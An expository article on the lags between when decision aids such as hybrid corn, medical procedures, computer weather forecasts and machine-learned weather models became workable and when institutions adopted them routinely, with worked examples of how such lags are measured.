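# Historical lags between technical feasibility and institutional adoption of decision aids

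## What an adoption lag is and how it is measured

A decision aid is a method or device that produces a forecast, score or recommendation for someone who has to decide. Examples include computer weather forecasts, the point scores that help doctors judge which patients need a scan, the credit scores that banks consult before lending, and the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Many institutions adopted aids like these years or decades after someone had shown that they worked, a delay researchers call an adoption lag. Some institutions made the opposite mistake and adopted aids that did not yet work well.

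An adoption lag is the time between two dates. When people disagree about how long a lag was, they have usually measured it from different starting events.

### The dates and the two lags

The *incumbent method* is the way people made the judgement before the aid, usually by leaving it to someone with long experience. An aid's *demonstration date* is when someone first showed that it worked at all. Its *parity date* is when it first matched or beat the incumbent method in a fair test under working conditions, with the data and time people have on the job. *Routine use* begins when an institution relies on the aid in its ordinary work rather than in trials and pilots. The *readiness lag* runs from the demonstration date to the parity date. The *institutional lag* runs from the parity date to routine use, and is negative if an institution adopts the aid before the aid reaches parity.

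The measured length of an adoption lag depends heavily on the start date, as an invented case shows. A river authority has a head keeper who decides, from thirty years of experience, when to warn the towns downstream. In 1948 an engineer publishes an equation that predicts river height from upstream rainfall, and it reproduces three past floods. It is useless for warnings because the rain gauges are in remote valleys and someone reads them only once a day. By 1971 the gauges send their readings by radio. The authority runs the equation alongside the keeper for two flood seasons and finds them equally good on the same storms. Duty officers start consulting the equation every day in 1979, a year after a bad flood and a public inquiry.

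Here the readiness lag is 23 years and the institutional lag is 8. A critic who counts from 1948 can accuse the authority of delaying a good idea for 31 years, while defenders who count from 1971 will concede only 8, and both have their dates right. If a neighbouring authority on a similar river had installed the equation in 1966, its institutional lag would have been minus five years, and for those five years its warnings would probably have been worse than those of its own keeper.

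The story also illustrates other terms needed for the history of decision aids. The radio gauges are a *complement*, something else the aid needs to be useful. Data, computers, trained staff or a change in the law can also be complements. *Parallel running* means operating the equation alongside the keeper and scoring both on the same storms. The inquiry is an *adoption driver*, a condition that made the institution start or widen its use of the aid. Use is *advisory* if the duty officers may ignore the output, and *binding* if the output settles the matter unless an officer records an exception.

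### The diffusion curve

A single river authority has a single date of routine use. Thousands of hospitals or banks have thousands, and the usual way to describe how a new thing spreads among many users comes from farming. Hybrid corn is seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, and the best hybrids outyield the older varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain why American states differed so widely in how much of it they planted. In each state the hybrid share of the corn acreage rose along an S, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it neared a limit. He fitted the shares with the logistic function:

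P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of acreage planted with hybrids in year t. K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b sets the speed, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the distance left to the ceiling, so it is fastest when the share is half the ceiling.

The time a state takes to get through the bulk of the change follows from b alone. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt, a straight line in t. When P is 10% of the ceiling, the ratio P / (K − P) is 1/9, and its logarithm is about −2.2. When P is 90% of the ceiling, the ratio is 9 and the logarithm is about +2.2. The line therefore has to climb 4.4 units, and it climbs b units a year, so the passage from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/b years. Three states from the dissertation in which Griliches first did this work show the range:

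| State | Speed b | Ceiling K | Reached 10% of ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1.02 | 1.00 | about 1936 | 4.3 |
| Tennessee | 0.34 | 0.80 | about 1943 | 12.9 |
| Alabama | 0.51 | 0.80 | about 1948 | 8.6 |

The raw figures for Iowa match the curve. Hybrids covered 6% of the state's corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940. Tennessee took three times as long to approach a lower ceiling.

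Alabama's farmers started adopting hybrid corn a dozen years after Iowa's, but once they began they moved faster than Tennessee's. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and farmers in the South had no satisfactory ones before the mid-1940s. Griliches therefore separated the lag in availability from the lag in acceptance, and he thought it made no sense to blame southern farmers for the lag in availability. He also used yield tests to find the first year in which hybrids clearly outyielded the old varieties in each area, which is close to a parity date for corn. That year and the year in which hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling were only about two years apart on average.

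Other starting points for the same crop give very different lags. The botanist G.H. Shull proposed crossing inbred lines in 1908, and in 1918 Donald F. Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, found the double cross that made the seed practical to produce. Iowa reached 10% about 28 years after Shull's proposal and 18 years after Jones's discovery. People close to the work did not expect it to go faster. Henry A. Wallace, who founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed, wrote in 1925 that nobody yet had such seed for sale and predicted, correctly at least for Iowa, that the revolution would come within 10 or 15 years.

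Griliches used the curve to summarize the data. He estimated its ceiling, K, by eye, replotting the data on special graph paper until they lay on a straight line, and he left out the observations nearest the floor and the ceiling. In *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980), Dixon studied the same crop again with later data, better estimating techniques and other measures of the speed of diffusion.

A count of adopters also doesn't show how much each one uses a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use. This matters for decision aids because a hospital that computes a risk score for one patient in ten counts as an adopter, though it is far from using the score routinely.

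### Forty-five years across countries

The broadest estimate of adoption lags is for whole countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that on average a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

They did not look up arrival dates in archives. They inferred them from the shape of later usage. In their model, use of a technology grows very fast just after it arrives and then settles towards a steady trend, so a country whose usage is still bending sharply must have started recently, however much or little it uses. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), write the core of the method like this:

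log of usage in year t = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and β₁ captures how intensively a country uses the technology. The logarithm makes the curve bend. Comin and Hobijn adjusted for income. They estimated the trend and the strength of the bend from American data, which they trusted most, and applied both estimates to every other country. That left two unknowns for each country, the level (β₁) and the lag (D).

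Comin and Hobijn (2008) used steam and motor merchant ships as an example in an earlier version of the paper. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. The usage paths imply adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

The method does not always work. In that version they had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs but kept 836, discarding most of the others because the method estimated that adoption came more than ten years before the invention. Among the pairs they kept, the mean lag was 47 years and the median 35, so some very long lags raise the mean. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. On average, a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter.

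Fink and colleagues have since extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They find an average lag of 41 years, with a range from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 117 for mechanical spindles. For electric cars, they measure from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years. For much of that time, electric cars were worse than petrol cars for most drivers, mainly because of their batteries. A large part of those 37 years is therefore readiness lag, in the terms used for the river authority. Measuring from invention does not separate readiness lag from reluctance.

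### Seventeen years in medicine

Writers on health policy often repeat the claim that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. They usually cite *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a 2000 review by Balas and Boren.

The calculation behind the 17-year estimate began with nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for diabetics. For each procedure, the researchers divided the current rate of use by the number of years since a landmark trial. The average was 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace use would take 15.6 years to rise from zero to 50%. They subtracted 6.3 years, the minimum time for evidence to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for putting the evidence into practice. They then added estimates of the earlier stages from other studies, for a total of 17 years.

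Procedures vary widely around this average. The same division, done for each procedure with Balas and Boren's figures, gives about 8 years to reach 50% for cholesterol screening and 45 for thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. A straight line from zero is also an odd model if Griliches was even roughly right that adoption follows an S-curve, because the yearly gain then depends on when it is measured.

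The Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) still relied on Balas and Boren to put the lag at about 15 to 20 years, which it called unnecessarily long.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that measured lags in health research and found few that they could compare. Some researchers measured from ethical approval, and others from publication or the synthesis of a drug. They measured to publication, a guideline or market approval, and only one study measured to use in practice. Three separate estimates came to 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process, and Morris and colleagues suspected that the limits of citation indexes and other records might have capped all three. They also objected to adding up averages from unrelated studies. One stage in Balas and Boren's chain ranged from 6 to 13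 years, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years.

The estimate for that stage came from a study of heart attack treatment, and it again shows how much a measured lag depends on the start date. Balas and Boren concluded from the study that experts took 13 years to recommend thrombolytic drugs, counting from the trials that showed a benefit. Morris and colleagues cited the same study but gave six years, counting from a review of the evidence. According to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, the figure Morris and colleagues doubted became more popular after their review appeared.

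### Which lags people count, and which were costly

All of these averages come from things that people eventually adopted. Fink and colleagues, following earlier work, chose major technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. Balas and Boren chose procedures supported by a landmark trial. They opened their argument with Oliver Wendell Holmes, who urged doctors in 1843 to wash their hands before examining pregnant women, though the profession took decades to agree.

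Lists of late adoptions like these leave out the methods that institutions were right to reject. Suppose a hospital rejects nine worthless scoring systems over a generation and adopts a good tenth one 20 years late. A historian who collects late adoptions will find one case, with a lag of 20 years. The nine sound rejections leave little record, because few people write the history of a method that was rightly forgotten. Such lists therefore make institutions look worse at judging new methods than they were, and they don't show how often institutions were right to hold off.

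Average lags for recent technologies are also biased downward, because countries that have yet to adopt them are left out. For example, 4G dates from 2009, so data ending in 2023 cannot include a lag longer than 14 years. This may explain some of the apparent speeding up of adoption over time, but hardly all of it, because lags had been falling steadily long before the digital era.

Even a correctly measured lag does harm only if the aid was better than what it replaced. In the river example, the equation was only as good as the keeper in 1971, so waiting did no harm at first. If by 1975 it was catching one flood a year that the keeper missed, the delay from then until 1979 resulted in four lost warnings. If the neighbouring authority's equation missed one more flood a year than its keeper between 1966 and 1971, adopting it too early resulted in five lost warnings.

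In medicine, a lag can be harmful or justified. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that the health gains from British cardiovascular research returned 9% a year on the money spent, assuming a 17-year lag. The return would have been 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag. They also report that doctors gave lidocaine as a preventive after heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective. An institution that was slower than its peers to adopt lidocaine would have been right, and Morris and colleagues complain that most writing on the subject treats every lag as unwelcome.

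### Lags with a deadline

A state that adopted hybrid corn late lost some harvests and then caught up. Late adoption of decision aids would be harder to make up for with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or does so much faster. Governments and companies would have to make some of their most important decisions before or during the change, and an aid that enters routine use afterwards cannot help with any of them. Forecasts of when this will happen vary widely. If institutions had ten years, an adoption lag of 8 years would leave two years of use, and a lag of 12 would leave none. This time pressure also makes it tempting to adopt an aid before it reaches parity, which could mean making the largest decisions on worse advice than people already had. Individuals can now start using AI tools quickly. The *World Intellectual Property Report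 2026* contrasts the telegraph and the car, which took around four decades to reach countries around the world, with ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. But those users were trying out a website, and a ministry or hospital has much more to settle before it relies on such a tool for its ordinary decisions.

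## Computer weather forecasts, 1904 to 1965

Weather services now calculate their forecasts from the laws of physics, a method called numerical weather prediction. Until the 1950s they relied on forecasters' judgment. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes how forecasters plotted pressure and other readings on a map, drew lines through points of equal pressure, and used experience, memory and rules of thumb to judge where storms would go next. Britain's first routine computer forecast came 61 years after the first plan to replace this practice. Several countries adopted numerical weather prediction at different times, so we can compare what delayed each of them.

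### How the calculation works

Weather stations, ships and balloons report pressure, temperature and wind from scattered places, and meteorologists have to turn these reports into values at the points of a regular grid before a computer can make a forecast. *The Meteorological Auto Code (MAC) and Numerical Weather Prediction (NWP) at SMHI* (Bengtsson, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for this that dates from 1955. The method takes a recent short forecast as a first guess, corrects the value at each grid point towards the observations around it, and repeats the correction using observations from a smaller area each time.

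The equations of physics then give the rate at which each quantity is changing at each grid point. Multiplying that rate by a short interval gives the change over the interval. For a wind speed u, the scheme that Shuman (1979), in *Weather Prediction*, sets out comes to this:

u(next step) = u(previous step) + 2Δt × (rate of change of u now)

Δt is the length of one time step. It is multiplied by 2 because the calculation jumps from the step before the present one to the step after it. The computer does this for every quantity at every point, then repeats the process until the forecast reaches tomorrow.

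Frederick Shuman, who worked on the first American models, used the simplest useful one, the barotropic model, as his example. It treats the atmosphere as a single layer and predicts the wind and pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, where roughly half the air lies above. It cannot generate a new storm, because a single layer leaves out the temperature contrasts from which storms draw their energy, but experienced forecasters could often infer one from the predicted pattern.

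The time step Δt must be shorter than Δ/c, where Δ is the distance between grid points and c is the speed of the fastest signal in the model. Otherwise the errors grow exponentially and swamp the forecast. Shuman put c below 240 metres per second, and the points on his grid were 150 km apart at their closest, so the limit was about 625 seconds and he used ten minutes. A one-day forecast therefore took 144 steps. With 4,000 grid points and about 100 instructions per point per step, it needed about 60 million instructions, or 45 to 60 minutes on the IBM 701, the American weather services' first computer. Better forecasts had to wait for faster computers because halving the distance between points quadruples their number and doubles the number of steps, so the computer must do eight times the work.

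### Bjerknes's plan and Richardson's failure

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by establishing the present state of the atmosphere from observations and then using the laws of motion to work out how it would change. He listed seven quantities to predict and seven equations to predict them with. He had no way to solve the equations numerically, so he hoped to use graphical methods, drawing each new set of charts from the last. In the same year, Max Margules showed that an obvious way to predict pressure, adding up the air flowing into and out of a column, would fail because small errors in the measured winds produce enormous errors in the pressure (Lynch, *Richardson's Forecast*, 2004).

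Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, heard of Bjerknes's plan when he joined Britain's Meteorological Office in 1913, and he tried to carry it out. He did much of the work while serving in an ambulance unit in France during the First World War. Morone and Gillis write in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* that a six-hour forecast took him six weeks with a slide rule and a table of logarithms. He calculated that surface pressure in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa). Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, and the actual pressure hardly changed that day.

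Richardson published the full calculation in 1922 and traced its error to the winds he had started from. Lynch later confirmed this diagnosis by programming Richardson's method on a computer. With the original data, the program gave a pressure change of 145.4 hPa. After Lynch filtered the data to bring the winds and pressures into balance, it gave a reasonable change of −0.9 hPa.

Richardson's method was therefore close to working in 1922, but nobody could have known that at the time. The only worked example had failed badly, and Richardson estimated that keeping pace with the weather would take 64,000 people calculating by hand. His book got mostly favourable reviews, but almost nobody took up the work. An institution that ignored it was being sensible, given the evidence it had, so neither 1904 nor 1922 can serve as the demonstration date.

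### The missing complements

The calculation needed observations from high in the atmosphere, and the means of collecting them developed slowly. Shuman (1977) describes the American history in *Numerical Weather Prediction*. From 1894 the weather service flew instrumented box kites, but they reached only about 1.5 km, took several men and several hours to fly, and never operated from more than six stations. In 1909 observers began tracking small balloons by telescope, which gave winds up to 6 km when clouds did not hide the balloon. By 1937 instrumented aeroplanes were flying daily from about 30 airports, but only to about 4 km and in decent weather. The radiosonde, a balloon-borne instrument package that radios back pressure, temperature and humidity, came into regular service around the Second World War. Shuman judged that a "barely adequate" network existed only from the 1940s, and only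 over populated land.

Richardson also lacked some of the necessary mathematics. In the 1920s, after he had done his calculations, Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy worked out a limit on the length of the time step. His steps exceeded it, so a longer forecast by his method would have broken down even with balanced data. In the late 1940s Jule Charney, an American meteorologist, found a way to ease the limit. The fast signals that force a short step are mostly gravity waves, which matter little to the weather, and Charney derived simplified equations that leave them out.

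The last requirement for numerical forecasting was a computer. The mathematician John von Neumann was building one at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he chose weather forecasting as one of its first large problems. Because his machine was late, Charney's group borrowed the ENIAC, an electronic computer at an Army site in Maryland, in 1950 and worked on it around the clock for 33 days. They produced four 24-hour forecasts with a barotropic model, each taking about 24 hours to compute. The predicted large-scale flow reasonably resembled what had happened, and Charney later said the group was rather surprised that the predictions were so good.

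The demonstration date is therefore 1950. The four forecasts were still some way from parity, because they were ready no sooner than the weather they predicted. Computing time soon became less of an obstacle, since von Neumann's own machine could do the same job in about five minutes.

### The United States: forecasts that nobody could use

The heads of the American civilian, air force and naval weather services acted quickly. They agreed to each supply a third of the staff and money for a Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit, and told it to produce daily forecasts instead of developing tools for human forecasters. Sources disagree about when it started. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025), a comparison of five countries, gives 1 July 1953. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which now runs the civilian service, gives 1 July 1954, as do Morone and Gillis, who worked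 there. The later date is almost certainly right, since Yang also says the proposal for a joint unit only reached the three chiefs in the summer of 1953.

The unit installed its IBM 701 in March 1955. It issued its first forecast on 6 May and was issuing two a day by the middle of the year, according to the biographical page *Frederick Gale “Bud” Shuman (1919-2005)*. NOAA's *Our History* calls the results "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters". In a 1989 retrospective quoted in *The IBM 7090 Era in Numerical Weather Prediction (1959–1969)*, Shuman wrote that the service quickly discovered very serious defects in its models.

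Part of the trouble was a misleading test. The Princeton group had built models with two and three layers, which, unlike the barotropic model, can generate storms. After some tuning, these models reproduced a severe storm of Thanksgiving 1950 fairly well, and the unit picked a three-layer version for its first routine forecasts. Lynch calls the Thanksgiving success "something of a fluke", because in daily use the multi-layer models consistently did worse than the single-layer one. Wiin-Nielsen (1991), in *The birth of numerical weather prediction*, names two causes of the early failures. The models mishandled the very long waves that circle the globe, and they relied on a simplified relation between wind and pressure that was inconsistent with the rest of the equations.

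After trying a two-layer model in 1956, the unit went back in 1958 to a single-layer model with better numerical methods. The new version covered most of the Northern Hemisphere and ran on a faster computer, the IBM 704, which also calculated the starting values on the grid from the raw observations. It produced the first American computer forecasts that forecasters found useful.

The unit's three years of bad forecasts were useful. Morone and Gillis credit the daily schedule with exposing the models' faults quickly and forcing practical solutions, and Yang agrees. That is plausible, but no similar unit with the same computers worked on the problem without a daily deadline, so there is no direct comparison. The bad forecasts did little harm because forecasters kept making their own charts throughout.

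### The skill record

The unit and its successors scored their forecasts from the start, and the record is the longest of its kind. It uses a measure called S1, which Teweles and Wobus published in 1954. S1 compares the forecast differences in pressure between neighbouring points with the differences that occurred. It adds up the errors over the map, divides by the sum of the larger of the forecast and actual difference for each pair, and multiplies by 100. If the forecast difference is 6 units and the true one 8, for instance, that pair alone would score 2/8, or 25. Lower is better. Shuman treated a chart scoring 20 as virtually perfect and one scoring 70 as worthless, and converted the score to a percentage:

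skill = 2 × (70 − S1)

Over the first twenty years, American 36-hour forecasts of the flow at 5.5 km improved from an S1 of roughly 55, or 30% skill, to roughly 40, or 60% skill. A six-layer model with fuller equations, introduced in 1966, cut the one-day S1 by about five points, which raised skill by ten percentage points. Shuman estimated that the useful range of such forecasts grew from about three days to about six over the period.

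Better pressure charts did not necessarily produce better forecasts of rain. Forecasts of whether it would rain in Boston, Chicago and Washington improved gradually until the mid-1960s and then levelled off for about a decade. Forecasts of how much rain would fall improved sharply after 1960, when the national forecasting centre set up a specialist group of meteorologists to use the computer's output, but then barely improved for fifteen years. Computers matched human forecasters on the upper-air chart long before they matched them on the weather that the public cared about. Morone and Gillis report that human interpretation has consistently improved the computer's forecast throughout its history.

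### Sweden: two services, one computer

Sweden started routine computer forecasts before the United States, mainly because of Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish meteorologist who had made his career in America and returned home in 1947. The US Weather Bureau had in effect dismissed him in 1927 after he made a private forecast for the aviator Charles Lindbergh. Sörlin (2015), in *A Tribute to the Memory of Carl-Gustaf Rossby*, observes that he repeatedly relied on military money to secure his academic work, and he did so again in Stockholm.

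When it became clear that the United States would not license the export of computers, a Swedish state board built its own. Its second machine, BESK, ran from 1953 and was briefly the fastest in the world. Rossby had access to it, but computing time was expensive and daily forecasts needed a sponsor. He first asked the civilian weather service, the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute (SMHI), whose leaders were sceptical and thought that anything so experimental belonged in a university. He then approached Oskar Herlin, who ran the air force's weather centre. Herlin agreed because he thought that conventional forecasts for the next day had stopped improving, and because the cost was small beside a military budget.

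In September 1954 the armed forces held an exercise with 45,000 troops that required tracking simulated nuclear fallout. Fallout drifts with the upper winds, which a barotropic model predicts best. According to Yang, the computer forecasts did very well compared with the human ones. According to History of Information's *The Royal Swedish Air Force Weather Service Computes the First Routine Real-Time*, the air force issued forecasts for the North Atlantic three times a week from December. SMHI did not start until 1961, using the same computer.

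The air force took about three months to move from a successful test to routine use, and the civilian service, SMHI, took about seven years. SMHI had some reason to wait, because a single exercise is weak evidence of parity and the barotropic model was poor at predicting the rain and storms at ground level that SMHI's users wanted to know about. Bengtsson and colleagues, several of whom built the SMHI system, recall that its forecasters accepted the computer's guidance more readily once a three-layer model helped them more in severe weather.

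Forecasters in Sweden were also among the first who had to decide what to do when they disagreed with the computer. Its forecasts were advisory, and an anonymous user guide explained when to overrule them. The guide told forecasters to accept the computer's forecast in general, because it was by then more accurate than theirs, and listed the situations in which it was known to go wrong. The computer's forecast for Saturday could also change sharply between Wednesday and Thursday, and the public would notice that at least one version had to be wrong. The guide advised forecasters to keep some continuity from day to day where possible and otherwise to explain the change.

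### Britain: a slow start and a quick finish

Meteorological Office staff first discussed numerical forecasting with Imperial College in the spring of 1948. According to the Met Office's *History of numerical weather prediction*, Fred Bushby and Mavis Hinds completed the first British computer forecast in 1952. They used a grid of 12 by 8 points and borrowed computers, including one from the catering firm J. Lyons. One day's forecast took four hours to compute. From 1954 the researchers could use a computer at Manchester University, but only at night.

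Martin-Nielsen (2017), in *Scientific forecasting?*, collects the views of the office's senior people on computer forecasting. In its annual report for 1951–52, the office objected that the mathematics was only approximate and that there was no evidence a computer would do as well as a conventional forecaster. Reginald Sutcliffe, the director of research, worried that recruits who trained on computers would lack "the deep feeling for the weather systems" that real forecasters had. Yang quotes him as saying in 1956 that when machines could do the job well, "one satisfying profession will be lost to man". In 1960 he wrote that he was rather pleased that the method was not yet a great success. That same year his colleague C.J. Boyden said that nothing could adequately replace a forecaster's own judgement.

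The objection in the annual report was about accuracy. It was correct in 1952, since American computer forecasts were still worse than human ones several years later, but it had become much weaker by 1960. Sutcliffe's objection was regret about the loss of a craft, which no trial of accuracy could have answered, yet he was in charge of the research that would decide the matter.

Britain also lacked a good enough computer. Yang dates the funding for one to 1959, but Martin-Nielsen dates it to 1955 and the machine was delayed for the four years in between. Researchers ran a full trial of it under working conditions in 1960–61 and concluded that it was too slow and too unreliable. The office's choice of model had made the task harder. Its scientists thought that a single-layer model could not cope with British weather, so they worked on a three-layer model that needed more computing power than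 they had. Yang partly defends this choice, because the barotropic assumptions behind single-layer models fitted the weather of the eastern United States better than that of the Atlantic. But the Swedish air force was using a barotropic model over the North Atlantic from 1954.

By early 1965 a committee that oversaw the office's research had reported trials in which the computer's forecast charts were better than those made "by mind and hand". A faster computer, named Comet, arrived the same year. On 1 October John Mason, a 42-year-old physicist from Imperial College, took over as director. In his memoir, quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *November 2, 1965* (2025), he says the experimental forecasts for Atlantic flights struck him as systematically more accurate than the traditional ones. Senior staff wanted another six to twelve months of testing, but Mason overruled them. Routine computer forecasts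 began on 2 November, before more than 100 journalists and cameramen at the office's first press conference.

Mason's deputy thought the publicity a great risk, with reason. The forecast of cold winds and frost was correct, but according to Yang it was the best the computer would produce for several months. A bad forecast that day might have given the method a reputation that took years to repair. Mason had an interest in claiming in his memoir that the forecasts were ready, but the committee's report, which predates his arrival, supports him.

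Many forecasters still doubted the computer. According to the office's annual report at the start of 1967, some treated it as a second opinion and compared its forecasts with the human ones "all the time". This daily parallel running probably did much to settle the argument, since anyone who distrusted the computer could see within a day or two whether it or the human forecaster had been right. By the 1970s hardly anyone still objected. Within a year of arriving, Mason had also restricted the scientific grade to graduates with good degrees in mathematics or physics, so some of the doubters may have been outnumbered.

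### Japan, Canada and the part computers played

In Japan, Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University was publishing on computer weather forecasting in 1950, with its largest grant coming from a newspaper company. Nine years later, in 1959, the Japan Meteorological Agency bought an IBM 704 and began routine computer forecasts. In Canada, according to a history that Yang quotes, the leaders of the weather centre "really did not believe" in the method. Michael Kwizak, a research director, kept pressing for it, and the centre bought time on an aircraft maker's computer until it got its own in 1963.

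| Country | First computer for forecasting | Routine computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (air force) | 1953, shared with other users | December 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | May 1955, useful from 1958 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| Britain | 1959, replaced in 1965 | November 1965 |

Yang takes the close match between the two columns as a sign that access to computers decided how early a country started. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a weather service tends to buy a computer once it has decided to make computer forecasts, so sceptical leaders would delay both dates. Britain, the exception, is more informative because it had its own machine for six years before it issued a routine forecast.

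### Working out the lags

For the United States, the demonstration date is 1950. The parity date is harder to fix, because computer forecasts reached useful skill in 1958 but, according to Yang, began to outperform human ones in 1960. The unit issued forecasts twice a day from 1955. These dates give a readiness lag of 8 to 10 years and an institutional lag of minus 3 to minus 5 years. If routine use is instead dated from 1958, because forecasters did not rely on the computer until then, the institutional lag is zero or minus 2 years. NOAA once dated operational forecasting even earlier, from the unit's founding in 1954.

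In Britain, trials had shown by early 1965 that computer forecasts were as good as manual ones, and routine use began that November, so the institutional lag was less than a year. The readiness lag was about 15 years, or 13 if counted from Britain's own first computer forecast.

| | Demonstration | Parity | Routine use | Readiness lag | Institutional lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1950 | 1958–1960 | 1955 | 8 to 10 years | −3 to −5 years |
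| Britain | 1950 | early 1965 | November 1965 | about 15 years | under 1 year |

The table understates the British Meteorological Office's responsibility by implying that it was almost blameless. Unlike the southern corn farmers whom Griliches excused, the office had some control over how soon its forecasts were ready. It chose the more demanding model, and its director of research was not keen on the project. If Britain could have matched the American forecasts when they reached parity, its lag was 5 to 7 years.

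The documents do not show how much of that gap was due to attitudes and how much to late, underpowered computers. According to the Met Office's *Numerical Weather Prediction at 60*, the real breakthrough in 1965 was the arrival of the Comet computer. The office had gone fifteen years without a computer forecast good enough to issue, and the further delay that Mason refused to accept was at most a year.

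## Machine-learned weather models since 2022

Since 2022 weather services have been able to make forecasts with neural networks that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put such a model into operation three years after one first rivalled a physics-based model. American hurricane forecasters began using another within one season.

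### How a learned model steps the weather forward

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers give it the weather at a past moment, compare its prediction for a few hours later with what happened, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this hundreds of thousands of times.

Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how ECMWF built its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). In outline, the network is a function f:

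weather in 6 hours = f(weather now, weather 6 hours ago)

The network represents weather as wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities at the surface and at 13 levels above it, on a grid with points about 28 km apart. The developers first trained it on data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF makes that reconstruction by combining old observations with a physics-based model, so the network learns physics indirectly. The developers then trained it to forecast from its own output, adding one step at a time until the forecasts reached three days.

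A machine-learned model that advances six hours at a time needs 40 steps for a ten-day forecast. Under the rule that Shuman used in the 1950s, a simple physics model with the same grid would need steps of about two minutes, or about 7,000 steps in total. Modern physics models can take longer steps than that rule allows, but they still advance only minutes at a time. The AIFS finishes a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

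Training the models to minimise average squared error favours blurred forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm will bring 80-knot winds to one of two grid points, with equal chances, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one point is exactly right half the time and wrong by 80 knots at both points the other half, so its average squared error is 3,200. A forecast of 40 knots at both points describes weather that cannot happen, but it is always wrong by 40 knots, so its average squared error is only 1,600.

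### From the first rivals to daily use

In *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*, Chantry (2026), ECMWF's head of machine learning, dates the first competitive machine-learned weather models to 2022, though researchers at ECMWF and elsewhere had explored the idea in 2018. In February 2022, Ryan Keisler's model rivalled the main American global model, and the chip maker NVIDIA released FourCastNet, which was about 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's physics-based model. In November the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu-Weather, which tracked tropical cyclones more accurately than ECMWF's model. In December Google DeepMind's GraphCast showed comparable skill on many quantities. A year later Google DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is.

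ECMWF began building a prototype of its machine-learned model, the AIFS, in early 2023. In October 2023 it started running the AIFS four times a day alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and publishing the results. It made the AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, giving it round-the-clock support and running it permanently alongside the IFS. A 51-member ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025.

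The incumbent method was another computer model. The parity date depends on which test counts as fair. The late-2022 results came from past weather. If February 2022 is the demonstration date, dating parity to December 2022 gives a readiness lag of 10 months and an institutional lag of 26. Live running from October 2023 is closer to working conditions, and dating parity to then gives a readiness lag of 20 months and an institutional lag of 16. Even that date is too early, since the first day of a live trial cannot show a model's average skill. The total is three years either way. The United States took eight years to get from the ENIAC forecasts of 1950 to computer forecasts that its forecasters found useful.

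The date ECMWF made the AIFS operational does not show when forecasters in a given country began to rely on it, because ECMWF supplies both AIFS and physics-based forecasts and leaves national weather services to choose between them.

### What improved and what got worse

ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, including cyclone tracks, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Moldovan and colleagues tested the updated version on 2023, which they had excluded from training. For large-scale pressure and temperature patterns in the Northern Hemisphere, it gained 12 to 24 hours of lead time over the IFS, so its six-day forecast, for example, was about as good as the IFS forecast for five or five and a half days. Rain forecasts gained about a day. ECMWF (2025) reported similar gains for the ensemble, with surface temperature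 among the quantities that improved by up to 20%.

The weaknesses were mostly in forecasting extremes. Moldovan and colleagues found that the AIFS predicted too few days with more than 10 mm of rain and scored below the IFS in forecasting them. It also predicted too many partly cloudy skies and too few clear or overcast ones. Blurring would produce both errors, and the grid probably also contributes to the rain problem, since the IFS has a finer one with points 9 km apart. An early version forecast negative rainfall. The first operational version also had a fault in its rain forecasts, which ECMWF corrected in August 2025, six months after launch.

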